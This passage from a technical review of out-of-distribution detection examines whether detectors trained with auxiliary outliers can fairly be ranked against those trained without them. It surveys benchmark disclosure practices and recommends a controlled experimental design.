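Other repairs are partial. Shinohara and Aizawa found that averaging the weights of a CIFAR-100 network trained with outlier exposure lowered its accuracy from 73.9% to 69.9%. Their correction raised it to 72.7%, which recovers most of the loss from weight averaging but doesn't address any loss from exposure itself.

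Engineers can avoid the accuracy loss by leaving the classifier unchanged and training a separate network to detect outliers. But in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, such a network was much worse than outlier exposure at detecting CIFAR-100 images. A separate network could still reject unusual photographs that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

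## Whether comparing exposed and unexposed detectors is unfair

Outlier exposure changes the data a detector learns from, but readers usually consult a results table to find out which method is better. The case for ranking exposed and unexposed detectors separately rests on three premises:

1. A comparison of methods should keep everything else the same.
2. Auxiliary outliers belong to "everything else", like the network and the ID data.
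3. They can change a detector's scores considerably.

If all three hold, a ranking that mixes exposed and unexposed detectors attributes the effect of the data to the methods. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that two things change together, so a comparison can't separate their effects.

An experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues shows how large the error can be. They used outliers to fine-tune an existing detector called the confidence branch, which adds an output that estimates how confident the network should be. The table gives the false-alarm rate when each detector catches 95% of outliers.

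| ID data | MSP | Confidence branch | Confidence branch with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 38.7 | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.6 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.3 | 66.9 | 20.1 |

If a paper printed only the MSP column and the last column, the branch would appear to cut false alarms by 44 points on Tiny ImageNet, although without outliers it was slightly worse than MSP. On CIFAR-10, it would appear to cut them by 28.5 points, but 17.9 of those points came with the outliers. Plain MSP might have improved just as much with outliers, since exposure also greatly reduced its false alarms in the tests described earlier.

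### Testing the premises

The premise about scores is the easiest to check. Exposure changed scores and rankings in several of the earlier experiments, though on ImageNet-200 it moved AUROC by only about a point. Since the effect varies so much, readers can't correct a table that mixes exposed and unexposed detectors by subtracting a standard amount.

Few comparisons meet the ideal of keeping everything else the same. Exposed and unexposed detectors often differ in computation as well as data. With the batch sizes Bitterwolf and colleagues used, an exposed network processes three times as many images per training step. Pretraining may also have taught some networks about the test classes. These differences are further confounders, and they don't make the confounding from outliers acceptable.

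However, the premise applies only to comparisons of methods. A company buying a detector wants the best complete system, whether its gains come from the loss function or from training on web images.

Outliers are part of the outlier exposure method. Without them, the second term of its loss disappears, leaving an ordinary classifier with MSP. Comparing that classifier with an exposed copy is a fair test of outlier exposure because it tests the effect of the outliers. But the outliers are a confounder in other comparisons, such as testing a new scoring rule on an exposed network against KNN on an unexposed one.

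Defenders of mixed rankings can also point out that outliers are often free. Hendrycks and colleagues motivated their method by noting that varied images and text are "available in enormous quantities". If anyone can download them, defenders can argue, a method shouldn't lose its place in the ranking for using them.

One reply is that the availability of outlier data differs by field. Photographs of everyday objects are plentiful, but X-rays of diseases missing from a hospital's records are not. Free collections also need to have ID examples removed before they are safe to use. Fukuda and Aizawa count this as extra preprocessing work, and *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling* (2022) argues that it requires human supervision. That paper's method instead transforms the auxiliary images so that ID data are rare among them.

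The most useful outliers may also be the hardest to get. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that generated images close to CIFAR-100 improved a CIFAR-100 detector more than images of house numbers did. Close outliers are scarcer than random pictures, and checking that none of them belongs to a known class takes more care.

Even with plenty of images, training on them can fail. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) left outlier exposure out of its comparison because the method's developers couldn't get it to work on full-sized ImageNet-1K photographs, though it had worked on Tiny ImageNet. Shen and colleagues have since trained several exposed detectors on ImageNet-1K.

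The other reply is that rival methods can use free data too. If a new detector and an old one can both train on the same web pictures as outliers, the pictures being free is a reason to train both detectors on them, rather than only the new one, before comparing the two.

*Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty* (2023) takes this approach. Its method synthesizes its own outliers, and the paper compares it with three methods that need a supplied outlier dataset. "For fair comparison", the paper gives those methods outliers from the distribution used in its own synthesis. This removes one confounder but may introduce a milder bias, because the distribution suits the new method's synthesis, while the other methods might do better with a collection of real photographs. Using the same data is fairest when the data were not chosen to suit one of the methods.

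### Whether outliers should stay unknown

Another objection is that detectors are meant to catch real outliers, which are unknown in advance, so a detector that trains on outliers seems to get help that no deployed system could have.

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) gives an early version of this worry. It objects to adding a "None" class to a classifier because the model would have to become much more complex to capture everything that belongs there. *GAFD-CC* (2025) gives a recent version, warning that auxiliary outliers can bias a detector towards the types it has seen, and cites this as a reason to prefer post-hoc methods.

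Hendrycks and colleagues accept that real outliers are unknown, so they keep the auxiliary and test outliers disjoint and don't tune on the test outliers. Under these rules, the detector has to apply what it learned from some outliers to others it has never seen. Exposure is then as legitimate as training a classifier on some photographs of dogs and testing it on others.

This answer does not specify how similar the two sets may be. Disjoint sets can still share classes or a source, which makes the test easier than it looks. But if the sets have almost nothing in common, the Wasserstein bound from Wang and colleagues guarantees little.

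*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a small experiment with a network trained on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus an outlier class containing cups and skyscrapers. When tested on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes, the network recognized bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A normal auxiliary dataset has hundreds of outlier classes rather than two, so the experiment exaggerates the problem. Still, it supports the paper's view that an "anything else" class needs examples representative of what the system will meet, which is unrealistic for self-driving cars.

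The objection is therefore more convincing as a warning about generalization than as a case against exposure. The same warning applies to unexposed detectors, because their scores also come from a handful of test sets. *A Less Biased Evaluation* found that the detectors of the time came close to random guessing as the images became larger and more realistic. Exposure adds a risk of its own, because researchers may choose auxiliary outliers with the test sets in mind.

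### What every detector assumes about outliers

Theoretical work since 2005 shows that unexposed detectors, like exposed ones, make assumptions about outliers. Ranking the two groups separately can give the impression that unexposed detectors are neutral.

**A reference distribution.** Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an input that is rare among normal data compared with some reference distribution. Let q(x) be the density of normal data at x and μ(x) the density of the reference. The input is anomalous if

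h(x) = q(x) / μ(x) ≤ ρ

where ρ is a chosen threshold. Normal data alone do not settle which inputs are anomalous, because the answer also depends on μ and ρ.

For example, suppose 6% of a machine's normal readings fall in a high range that covers 10% of the scale, and ρ is 0.5. If the reference spreads readings evenly over the scale, h is 0.06/0.10 = 0.6, and a high reading counts as normal. If the reference instead follows the machine's known faults, which produce high readings 40% of the time, h is 0.06/0.40 = 0.15, and the same reading counts as an anomaly.

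Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods, including nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly use the even reference. This choice matters because whether a distribution is even depends on how the data are represented. A distribution that is even over temperatures is uneven over their logarithms, and one that is even over pixel values is uneven over a network's features.

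They also show that finding anomalies is equivalent to a classification problem. A classifier learns to separate normal data from samples of the reference, with the reference weighted by ρ. Its ideal probability that x is normal is

h(x) / [h(x) + ρ] = q(x) / [q(x) + ρμ(x)]

which exceeds one half exactly when h(x) is above ρ. This is the formula for r(x) from the section on how outlier exposure works, with the auxiliary outliers as the reference and λ as the threshold. A network trained to separate ID photographs from web pictures thus uses the web pictures as its reference, where an ordinary density method uses an even spread.

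The result assumes that the reference covers every region where normal data occur and that almost no inputs lie exactly on the threshold. It doesn't identify the right reference, and it doesn't apply directly to scoring rules such as MSP, which don't estimate a density.

**No score works for all outliers.** In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that every rule that turns a single input into a single number does no better than guessing on some distributions of outliers. The result requires that different ID inputs can share a score, as they can under practically any rule for images.

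We can illustrate the idea of the proof with four images, A to D, that are equally common in the ID data. Two detectors score the images differently. A higher score means an image is less familiar, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Detector | Scores for A, B, C, D | AUROC if outliers are always A or C | AUROC if outliers are always C or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 50% | 75% |
| Second | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 75% | 50% |

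If the outliers are A and C in equal numbers, the first detector gives half of them a 1 and half a 2, as it does for ID images, so no threshold can separate the two groups. The second detector does better on these outliers, but it fails on C and D, where the first one succeeds. Which detector is better therefore depends on the outliers. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath draw the same conclusion about scoring rules in general.

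The outliers in this example are strange because each is also an ordinary ID image. The paper argues that such overlap is implausible for the usual benchmarks, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10 even with unlimited samples. Without overlap, a detector with the exact ID density would separate the two sets perfectly. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against all outliers, but it doesn't imply failure on any particular benchmark.

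**More ID data may not be enough.** Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether a detector trained only on ID data would eventually succeed with enough of it. They consider a set of situations, each of which pairs an ID distribution with a distribution of outliers. They call detection learnable for that set if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error its models allow, in every situation, as the ID data grow. The same rate of improvement must hold for all the situations.

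Detection isn't learnable when every possible situation is allowed, provided only that at least two of the available models disagree about which inputs to flag. This is because the ID and OOD distributions can overlap. Where an input could come from either one, the best decision depends on how common such outliers are, and ID data contain no information about that.

Detection can remain unlearnable even when overlap is ruled out. This happens when the models have limited complexity (a finite VC dimension, which networks normally have), each input has at least one model that would flag it, and there is no limit on how many different inputs a model can accept. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC, so using a measure without a threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

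For example, a detector might be trained on photographs of thousands of dogs, none of them huskies. A husky may be a rare member of the ID data or belong to a class that the detector should flag, and the photographs are consistent with both.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable when ID and OOD data don't overlap, if the number of possible inputs is finite and the model is flexible enough. A detector could then memorize every ID input and flag everything else. Digital images meet the first condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32×32 pixels, so the guarantee has little practical value.

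A gap between ID data and outliers is more useful. If outliers always lie more than 2 units from every possible ID input, a detector can accept any input within 2 units of a training example and flag the rest. It then accepts no outliers, and it flags ID inputs less often as the training examples fill the ID region. Fang and colleagues show that KNN succeeds under this kind of assumption, provided that the inputs lie in a bounded region and the ID classes are learnable.

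Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition by letting the amount of data needed vary between situations. Detection then becomes learnable with a gap alone, or without a gap if the two distributions don't overlap and either the ID data or the outliers have a sufficiently smooth density. A lack of overlap is still not enough by itself. They suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have such favourable properties.

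### Whether unexposed detectors are neutral

Expecting a gap between in-distribution data and outliers is an assumption about outliers, just as a choice of auxiliary outliers is. A gap is plausible between CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, but much less plausible between CIFAR-10's trucks and CIFAR-100's pickup trucks, which may look almost the same.

Unexposed classifiers also rely on the features they learned from their ID classes. In *Answer the Wrong Questions*, a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks was used to detect dogs. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance, because the network could distinguish its training classes without the features that separate dogs from cats.

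The best features also depend on the outliers. The same researchers reduced the features of an ImageNet network to the 32 directions most useful for one set of new classes. Detection improved on that set but got worse on textures and on a collection of plant and animal photographs. Without examples of outliers, researchers can't tell which directions to keep.

Given these theorems, an unexposed detector is still useful for showing how well developers can do without collecting outliers, but its score depends on how well its assumptions match the test. The theorems don't justify ranking exposed and unexposed detectors together, because confounding arises whenever one detector has an input that another lacks, whether or not either is neutral. They also don't show that exposure solves the problem. Auxiliary outliers help to the extent that they are informative about the real ones, so using them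 also relies on an assumption.

### A clinic, a fixed classifier and a factory

Suppose a small clinic sorts photographs of skin into five known conditions and has no images of any others. A detector trained on hundreds of other skin diseases may top a ranking that mixes exposed and unexposed detectors, but the clinic can't build it. The clinic needs a ranking of detectors that were neither trained nor tuned on outliers. It could still download everyday photographs to use as outliers, which might help it catch an accidental picture of a wall. But random pictures did little to help detect subtle product defects in experiments by Liznerski and colleagues, and an unfamiliar rash may be just as subtle.

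A company that has bought a classifier whose weights it can't change can still apply energy if it has access to the logits, or KNN if it has access to the activations, but it can't use outlier exposure. If its KNN detector loses to an exposed one, the comparison is fair to the two systems, since being unable to learn from outliers is a real limitation, but it is unfair to treat the result as a judgment of KNN, because somebody else could run KNN on an exposed network.

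A factory, by contrast, may have photographs of most of the defects it expects. Suppose two detectors raise equally many false alarms. The exposed one catches 98% of known kinds of defect and 60% of new kinds, and the unexposed one catches 85% and 75%. If 90% of defects are of known kinds, the exposed detector catches 94.2% overall and the unexposed one 84%. If 30% are, the figures are 71.4% and 78%. If all defects are equally serious, the exposed detector is the better choice whenever known kinds make up more than about 54% of them. Excluding it from the comparison because it was trained on outliers would make no sense here.

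### Three questions

The disagreement about fairness is largely a disagreement about which question a ranking should answer. Each of the following calls for its own comparison:

- **Which method is better on equal data?** The competing methods should all train on the same outliers, or all do without. The two versions can have different winners. In the experiments by Wang, Vaze and Han, G-ODIN beat the maximum logit without exposure and lost to it with exposure.
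- **How much does exposure add?** The comparison is between a method and itself, with and without outliers. The answer holds for that method with those auxiliary and test outliers, and another scoring rule may gain more or less.
- **Which system suits a given deployment?** Exposed and unexposed detectors belong in the same ranking, provided that the people deploying them could obtain the same outliers. The test outliers should resemble what the system is likely to meet, in realistic proportions.

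A published table that mixes exposed and unexposed detectors comes closest to answering the question of which detector to deploy, but it helps only readers whose data and likely outliers resemble those in the experiment.

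## How benchmarks and leaderboards record the use of outlier data

A ranking that mixes detectors trained with and without outlier data can still help readers compare methods if they can tell which ones used outliers, because they can then set those aside and rank the rest. Whether readers can tell depends on what the benchmark's organizers ask participants to disclose.

Four benchmarks differ in how they record the use of outlier data. OpenOOD v1.5 covers image classifiers. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) tests whether networks that label every pixel of a street photograph can flag unfamiliar objects. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues) sets a similar task with other photographs. Task 2 of the Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events (DCASE) challenge is a yearly contest in detecting faulty machines by their sound.

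| Benchmark | Training on outliers | How results reflect it | What goes unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD v1.5 | Allowed, with a prescribed dataset | Separate groups in the paper's main table | Tuning on validation outliers |
| Fishyscapes | Allowed, if declared | A column in a shared table | Some choices based on validation outliers; the type of training outliers |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Allowed, with data of the participants' choice | A column in a shared table | Resemblance between training outliers and test objects |
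| DCASE Task 2 (2026) | Real anomalies banned, simulated ones allowed | No effect on the official score | The task counts as "unsupervised" even with simulated anomalies |

### OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues divide their main results into post-hoc methods, training methods without outlier data and training methods with it. They print the best result in each group in bold. For near-OOD data on CIFAR-10, they therefore bold one figure each for KNN, RotPred and outlier exposure, and mark no overall winner. A reader who has no outlier data can skip the last group.

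The benchmark also supplies the auxiliary outliers, so all methods that train with outliers use the same ones. The auxiliary outliers must not share categories with the test outliers, but they can come from the same source. A method can therefore train on TIN-597 and be tested on Tiny ImageNet.

The label "without outlier data" refers only to training. For post-hoc methods, the software can try several settings and keep the one with the best AUROC on validation data that include real outliers. In the ImageNet benchmarks, these outliers are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, and other images from the same collection form one of the three far-OOD test sets. Methods with adjustable settings can benefit from this search, but plain MSP has no settings to adjust. Still, this is much stricter than the earlier practice of tuning on the test outliers.

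Methods are hard to sort into these groups. OpenGAN, for example, appears among the post-hoc methods, although it trains a GAN and uses validation outliers to choose a checkpoint.

Pretrained models don't fit the groups either. Zhang and colleagues test CLIP and DINOv2, another large pretrained image model, in a separate comparison with an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They note that these models are an exception to the rule that classifiers are trained on the ID training images. The separate comparison keeps the pretrained models out of the main ranking, but it doesn't establish which test classes were in their pretraining data.

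For ImageNet-1K, the table has no results for exposed methods. Zhang and colleagues explain that it is difficult to find outliers that don't overlap with the test sets, and that no relevant method had succeeded at this scale. Overlap is easier to avoid for ImageNet-200. It has the same test outliers as ImageNet-1K, which exclude all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, so the 800 classes that ImageNet-200 leaves out can serve as auxiliary outliers. ImageNet-1K uses all 1,000 classes as ID data, so none are left over. Outliers could come from the larger ImageNet-21K, but one of the near-OOD test sets takes 980 categories from it.

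The second reason is out of date, since Shen and colleagues have trained several exposed detectors on ImageNet-1K. The missing results matter because Zhang and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods are more effective in large-scale settings, "particularly" on ImageNet-1K. On that dataset, they compared post-hoc methods only with other methods that don't train on outliers.

OpenOOD's website, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has six leaderboards, which were still for version 1.5 in January 2026. They differ by in-distribution dataset and by whether they cover standard or full-spectrum detection. None is reserved for detectors trained with outlier exposure or for those trained without it.

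The site also offers a program that evaluates new detectors. In its example, the user supplies a trained network, the name of the ID dataset, the image preprocessing and a scoring rule. These inputs don't show what the network was trained on, so the program can't distinguish an exposed ResNet-50 with MSP from an unexposed one. Any label for exposure has to come from the person who submits the result. Zhang and colleagues' plans for version 2 concern new tasks, such as object detection and language processing.

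### Street scenes

Blum and colleagues designed Fishyscapes to address a weakness of public test sets. If anyone can download both the ID data and the test outliers, a high score may come from a detector that recognizes unfamiliar objects in general or from a classifier trained to separate those two datasets, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

They therefore keep most of the test images private. One dataset, with objects pasted into street photographs, has 30 public images for validation and 1,000 hidden ones for testing. Another, with real objects on the road, has 100 public and 275 hidden images. Participants may use the public images to tune their methods but not to train them.

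Participants submit programs instead of predictions, so the organizers can run old entries on new data. The organizers planned to update a third dataset every three months with objects newly collected from the web. A program can't have trained on pictures collected after its submission, but it may have trained on other pictures of the same classes of object.

The results table has one column for methods that require retraining and another for methods that require OOD data. The figures below are percentages for average precision, which summarizes the precision-recall curve. Random scores would give less than 3%.

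| Detector | Retraining | OOD data | Web objects, March 2019 | Web objects, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | no | no | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | no | no | 50.4 | 36.5 |
| Feature density, minimum over layers | no | no | 78.9 | 41.9 |
| Feature density, weighted layers | no | yes | 73.2 | 40.4 |
| Bayesian network | yes | no | 52.1 | 54.7 |
| Uniform predictions on outliers | yes | yes | 33.8 | 43.9 |
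| Extra class for outliers | yes | yes | 52.9 | 56.8 |

Feature density measures how common a pixel's features are in the training data. The Bayesian network makes several predictions with parts of it randomly switched off and measures how much the predictions differ. The last two detectors were trained on "void" pixels, which belong to none of the classes in Cityscapes, the street photo dataset that supplies the ID data.

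The two columns let readers skip methods they can't use. A company that can't change its network can ignore rows that require retraining, and one without outliers can ignore rows that require OOD data. Blum and colleagues also report how well each network still labels ordinary street scenes. The score fell from 80.3% to 70.4% with the extra class, but only to 79.0% with uniform predictions.

However, the distinction between detectors that use outliers and those that don't is not always clear. The weighted version of feature density counts as using OOD data because Blum and colleagues fitted its layer weights on validation images that contain outliers. The nearest-neighbour detector isn't counted this way, although they also chose its single layer on the validation set. Choosing one layer amounts to giving it a weight of one and the others zero. Both detectors therefore depend on the outliers,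 though the weighted version extracts more information from them.

The ranking also changed when the test changed. In March, the best detector used no outliers and led the extra class by 26 points. By June, the organizers had improved how they blended pasted objects into the photographs, and the extra class came first, two points ahead of the Bayesian network. Feature density had probably benefited from visible traces of the pasting. Changing a dataset over time makes it harder to train for the test, but scores from different versions aren't comparable.

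The organizers later required every entry to state whether it used OOD data in training, and they check the answer against the linked paper. By December 2020, the best entry on each dataset used OOD data. The declaration covers only training, so it would not record the use of validation outliers to choose a layer.

Chan and colleagues recommend a network trained on Cityscapes but let participants choose the network and the training data. For the methods they tested, OOD data means anything labelled with classes other than those in the Cityscapes training set. Outlier training data can meet this definition and still contain the kinds of objects that appear in the test photographs, such as animals.

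Their table lists exposed and unexposed methods together but marks those that require OOD data. The figures below give the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, for unknown objects anywhere in the scene and for obstacles on the road.

| Detector | OOD data | Unknown objects | Road obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | no | 28.0 | 15.7 |
| Image resynthesis | no | 52.3 | 37.2 |
| Road inpainting | no | – | 52.6 |
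| Extra class for void pixels | yes | 36.8 | 9.2 |
| SynBoost | yes | 56.4 | 70.3 |
| Maximized entropy | yes | 85.5 | 85.1 |

Image resynthesis and road inpainting reconstruct the photograph and identify places where the result differs from the original. SynBoost combines this approach with measures of the network's uncertainty. Maximized entropy trains the network to give uncertain predictions for outlier pixels, much as outlier exposure does for whole images.

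Maximized entropy beat the best detector without outlier exposure by more than 30 points on both tasks, but the extra-class method did worse than MSP on road obstacles. The table marks both methods as using OOD data, so readers can't tell from the mark how much the data helped or whether another method would do as well with the same outliers.

A yes-or-no column for outlier data gives the same entry to two versions of entropy training with very different results. The version that Blum and colleagues trained on void pixels had an average precision of 1.7% on their hidden photographs of real road objects. The version that Chan and colleagues tested reached 44.3% on the public validation photographs from the same dataset. The choice of outliers may explain only part of this gap, because the images and the training also differ.

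Chan and colleagues keep the correct labels private but publish the test images, 100 for unknown objects and 327 for obstacles. A team could label so few images by hand, or adapt its detector to them without labels. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may end up designing methods that suit these tests.

### Machine sounds

The DCASE contest has the strictest rule on real outliers. Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, explain that participants train only on the sounds of machines operating normally. For each of five types of machine, they get 990 recordings made under one set of conditions and ten under another, for instance at a different speed. The detector must then recognize faults that were not in its training data.

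Participants can develop their systems with labelled test recordings of seven types of machine that are not in the final test, including 100 faulty examples of each. They may use these recordings to choose settings, but not for training. Because the machines are different, this reveals less about the outliers in the final test than tuning on those outliers would.

According to DCASE's contest page, *Noise-aware Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection for Machine Condition Monitoring* (2026), participants could use only the outside datasets and pretrained models on a public list. Anyone could ask the organizers to add a resource that was freely available before 15 May 2026. The organizers chose that date to stop participants from building new resources around the final machines, whose normal recordings they planned to release afterwards. They locked the list on 1 June, when they released the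 test recordings. All participants thus had access to the same outside data, although they didn't have to use it.

The list includes large sound collections, such as AudioSet and Freesound, and many pretrained models. Participants may also use listed resources to simulate anomalies. For example, they could add a scraping noise from Freesound to a normal recording of a fan and train the detector to flag the result. This is outlier exposure with synthetic outliers. The organizers call the task "unsupervised" because no real faults are used in training, but an entry may still use outlier exposure.

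Recordings of other machines can also serve as outliers. The rules let participants train a detector for one type of machine on the normal sounds of all the others, so a valve detector could learn to treat fan sounds as unfamiliar. The previous contest's rules also allowed training recordings from earlier years, on the grounds that companies often have such recordings when they start monitoring a new machine (DCASE, 2025). The 2026 rules ban recordings from earlier years. Participants in the two contests were therefore allowed different data, even though both tasks were labelled "unsupervised".

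The final ranking uses an official score computed only from the detector's outputs. It is the harmonic mean of the AUROC for each machine under each set of conditions and a partial AUROC limited to false-alarm rates of up to 10%. The harmonic mean gives extra weight to poor results. For example, the harmonic mean of 90%, 90% and 45% is 67.5%, while the ordinary average is 75%. Simulated anomalies that help with only some machines will therefore raise the score less than they would raise an ordinary average. But readers can't tell from the score alone whether an improvement came from simulated anomalies or a better detector.

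The organizers' baseline is one reference point for performance without outside data. It is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, trained only on the supplied normal sounds. On the seven development machines, its average AUROC ranged from 38% to 77%, depending on the machine, the conditions and the scoring rule.

### Results in four recent papers

Researchers who publish a new method choose their own comparisons. Four papers from 2026 form a small sample. They propose RecOE, AOE, the AP-OOD text detector and Shinohara and Aizawa's corrected form of weight averaging.

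| Method | Unexposed rivals included | Same auxiliary data for exposed rivals | Results for the method without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecOE | yes | yes, in the test with 800 auxiliary classes | its full score requires outliers |
| AOE | yes | yes, the set prescribed by OpenOOD v1.5 | becomes ordinary training, so MSP is the reference |
| AP-OOD | yes | yes | yes |
| Corrected weight averaging | yes | yes | yes |

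All four papers compare exposed detectors with unexposed ones, which can reveal limits that comparing only exposed detectors would not. For example, RecOE narrowly loses to the unexposed Mahalanobis++ on far-OOD data.

In at least some tests, the four papers also compare their methods with others trained on the same outliers, which makes it easier to attribute a gain to the method. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, for example, ordinary outlier exposure achieved most of AOE's improvement over MSP, which readers can see because the paper reports results for all three methods.

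The papers on AP-OOD and corrected weight averaging report results for their new methods with and without outlier exposure. However, the AP-OOD version labelled "without outliers" is trained without them but still uses them for tuning. The same is true of the nearest-neighbour detector in Fishyscapes.

All four papers study outlier exposure directly, so they probably handle it more carefully than most papers do. We can't tell from their tables how often researchers who propose a method trained with outlier data compare it only with methods trained without such data.

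## How to design and report a fair comparison

To measure how much outliers helped a detector, researchers have to run the same method with and without them. Labeling the detector as exposed shows only that it was trained with outliers.

Some of the practices a fair comparison requires are already established. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues keep the classes of training, validation and test outliers apart, train most networks three times, and report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, with classification accuracy beside them. Hendrycks and colleagues reported scores before and after exposure in 2018. The design recommended below adds further controls, a results table and a disclosure list to these practices. None of the four benchmarks described in the previous section requires all of it.

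### Every method with and without outliers

In the basic design, researchers test each method with a network trained on ID data alone and with one also trained on auxiliary outliers. The architecture, ID data, training budget and test sets stay the same, and every method uses the same outliers.

Two methods then produce four scores. The table uses average AUROC values from the CIFAR-10 experiments by Wang and colleagues.

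| | Without exposure | With exposure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-ODIN | 97.21 | 89.84 | −7.37 |
| Maximum logit | 94.38 | 98.58 | +4.20 |
| G-ODIN's lead | +2.83 | −8.74 | −11.57 |

The number in the bottom right corner is the interaction, which is how much the gap between the two methods changes when both train on outliers. Subtracting the leads (−8.74 − 2.83) gives the same result as subtracting the changes (−7.37 − 4.20). If the interaction were zero, exposure would have helped both methods equally, and a comparison under one condition would also hold under the other.

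Suppose a paper compared only exposed maximum logit with unexposed G-ODIN. Maximum logit would win by 1.37 points, 98.58 to 97.21. That lead is the 4.20 points maximum logit gained from outliers minus the 2.83 points by which it trailed G-ODIN without them. A reader who had no outliers might switch to maximum logit and lose 2.83 points. A reader who had them might conclude that the choice hardly matters, although the two methods differ by 8.74 points when both use outliers.

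The interaction is negative on all six test sets, from −5.1 on house numbers to −16.8 on resized LSUN, so it isn't due to one unusual test set. But other results from Wang and colleagues show that it doesn't hold for every network and ID dataset.

| Network and ID data | G-ODIN's lead without exposure | G-ODIN's lead with exposure | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | +2.83 | −8.74 | −11.57 |
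| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | −0.51 | −9.04 | −8.53 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | −15.46 | −5.65 | +9.81 |

With DenseNet-121, another standard image network, maximum logit was already slightly ahead without outliers. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised G-ODIN's score by almost ten points and left maximum logit's unchanged, so the interaction has the opposite sign. A paper that measures an interaction on one ID dataset should therefore claim it only for that dataset.

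The size of an interaction also depends on the scale, because a method that starts near 100% has little room to improve. But a reversal in the order of two methods remains a reversal on any scale that keeps higher scores higher.

Zhang and colleagues already use a similar design for data augmentation, combining several ways of altering the training images with several scoring rules. On near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, AugMix raised MSP by 1.5 points and ASH by 4.0. Outlier exposure could replace AugMix in the same kind of table.

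### Equal training

Researchers often make an exposed detector by fine-tuning a copy of a finished classifier with outliers, then compare it with the original. The copy has trained for longer, so part of its improvement could come from the extra training. Hendrycks and colleagues, who mostly used this method, don't report results for a copy trained equally long without outliers.

A copy of the classifier fine-tuned on ID data alone separates the effect of extra training from the effect of the outliers. For example, if the original classifier has an AUROC of 90%, this copy has 91.5%, and a copy fine-tuned with outliers has 95%, then 1.5 of the five points gained come from extra training and 3.5 from the outliers. Shinohara and Aizawa included this control in the experiment described earlier, in which the order of four scoring rules stayed the same.

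Both copies should use the same learning rates and train on the ID images equally often. The exposed copy will still process more images per step because it also trains on outliers. Researchers can rule out this difference too by adding a second control that trains on extra ID images in place of the outliers.

Other details of training can matter more than exposure does. Wang and colleagues also trained their CIFAR-10 networks with different schedules and learning rates, and the average AUROC of maximum logit changed considerably:

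| Training | Main recipe | Alternative recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Without exposure | 94.4 | 85.1 |
| With exposure | 98.6 | 88.0 |

The two alternative recipes differ from each other, so only the left-hand column, which shows a gain of 4.2 points, comes close to a fair test of exposure. Comparing the unexposed network on the left with the exposed one on the right would suggest a loss of 6.4 points from exposure, and the opposite pairing would suggest a gain of 13.5.

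The recipe can also change how scoring rules rank. Adding ReAct to maximum logit lowered AUROC by 11.7 points on the exposed network in the main experiments, but raised it by 4.3 points on the exposed network trained with the alternative recipe. ReAct's poor results after exposure, discussed earlier, therefore can't be a general consequence of training on outliers.

The architecture needs to match for the same reason. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied outlier exposure to two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5% in one and from 28.4% to 14.0% in the other.

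### Several sets of outliers, checked for overlap

Researchers who use only one auxiliary set can't distinguish the effect of exposure from the effect of that particular set. For example, in Wang and colleagues' main experiments, which used 300,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, ReAct was harmful after exposure. When they used Flickr photographs instead, ReAct made almost no difference, lowering the AUROC of maximum logit by only 0.02 points.

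Two auxiliary sets from different sources are much better than one. Ideally, only one should come from the same source as a test set. The sets should be equal in size, or the network should at least see the same number of images from each, so that quantity doesn't explain any difference in results.

An overlap check prevents a different error, crediting a detector with recognizing new kinds of outlier when it has already trained on them. Established practice is to remove shared images and classes. Zhang and colleagues used WordNet to remove shared classes. The check should cover the ID classes as well as the test classes. Comparing class names can miss matches, so a further recommended step is to compare a sample of test outliers by eye with their nearest auxiliary images. The features used to find these images should come from a network that did not train on the auxiliary outliers, because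 that training may have moved the two sets closer together.

If the inspection finds suspicious matches, researchers can exclude those test images and recalculate AUROC without retraining. A large drop means much of the score came from close matches. Other kinds of overlap, such as a shared source, often can't be removed, but researchers can still report them.

### Strong simple baselines

A new method that trains on outliers should be compared with two simple baselines that use the same outliers: plain outlier exposure, and a network trained only to separate ID data from the auxiliary outliers. Without these baselines, a complicated method can get credit for improvements that any use of the same data would have produced.

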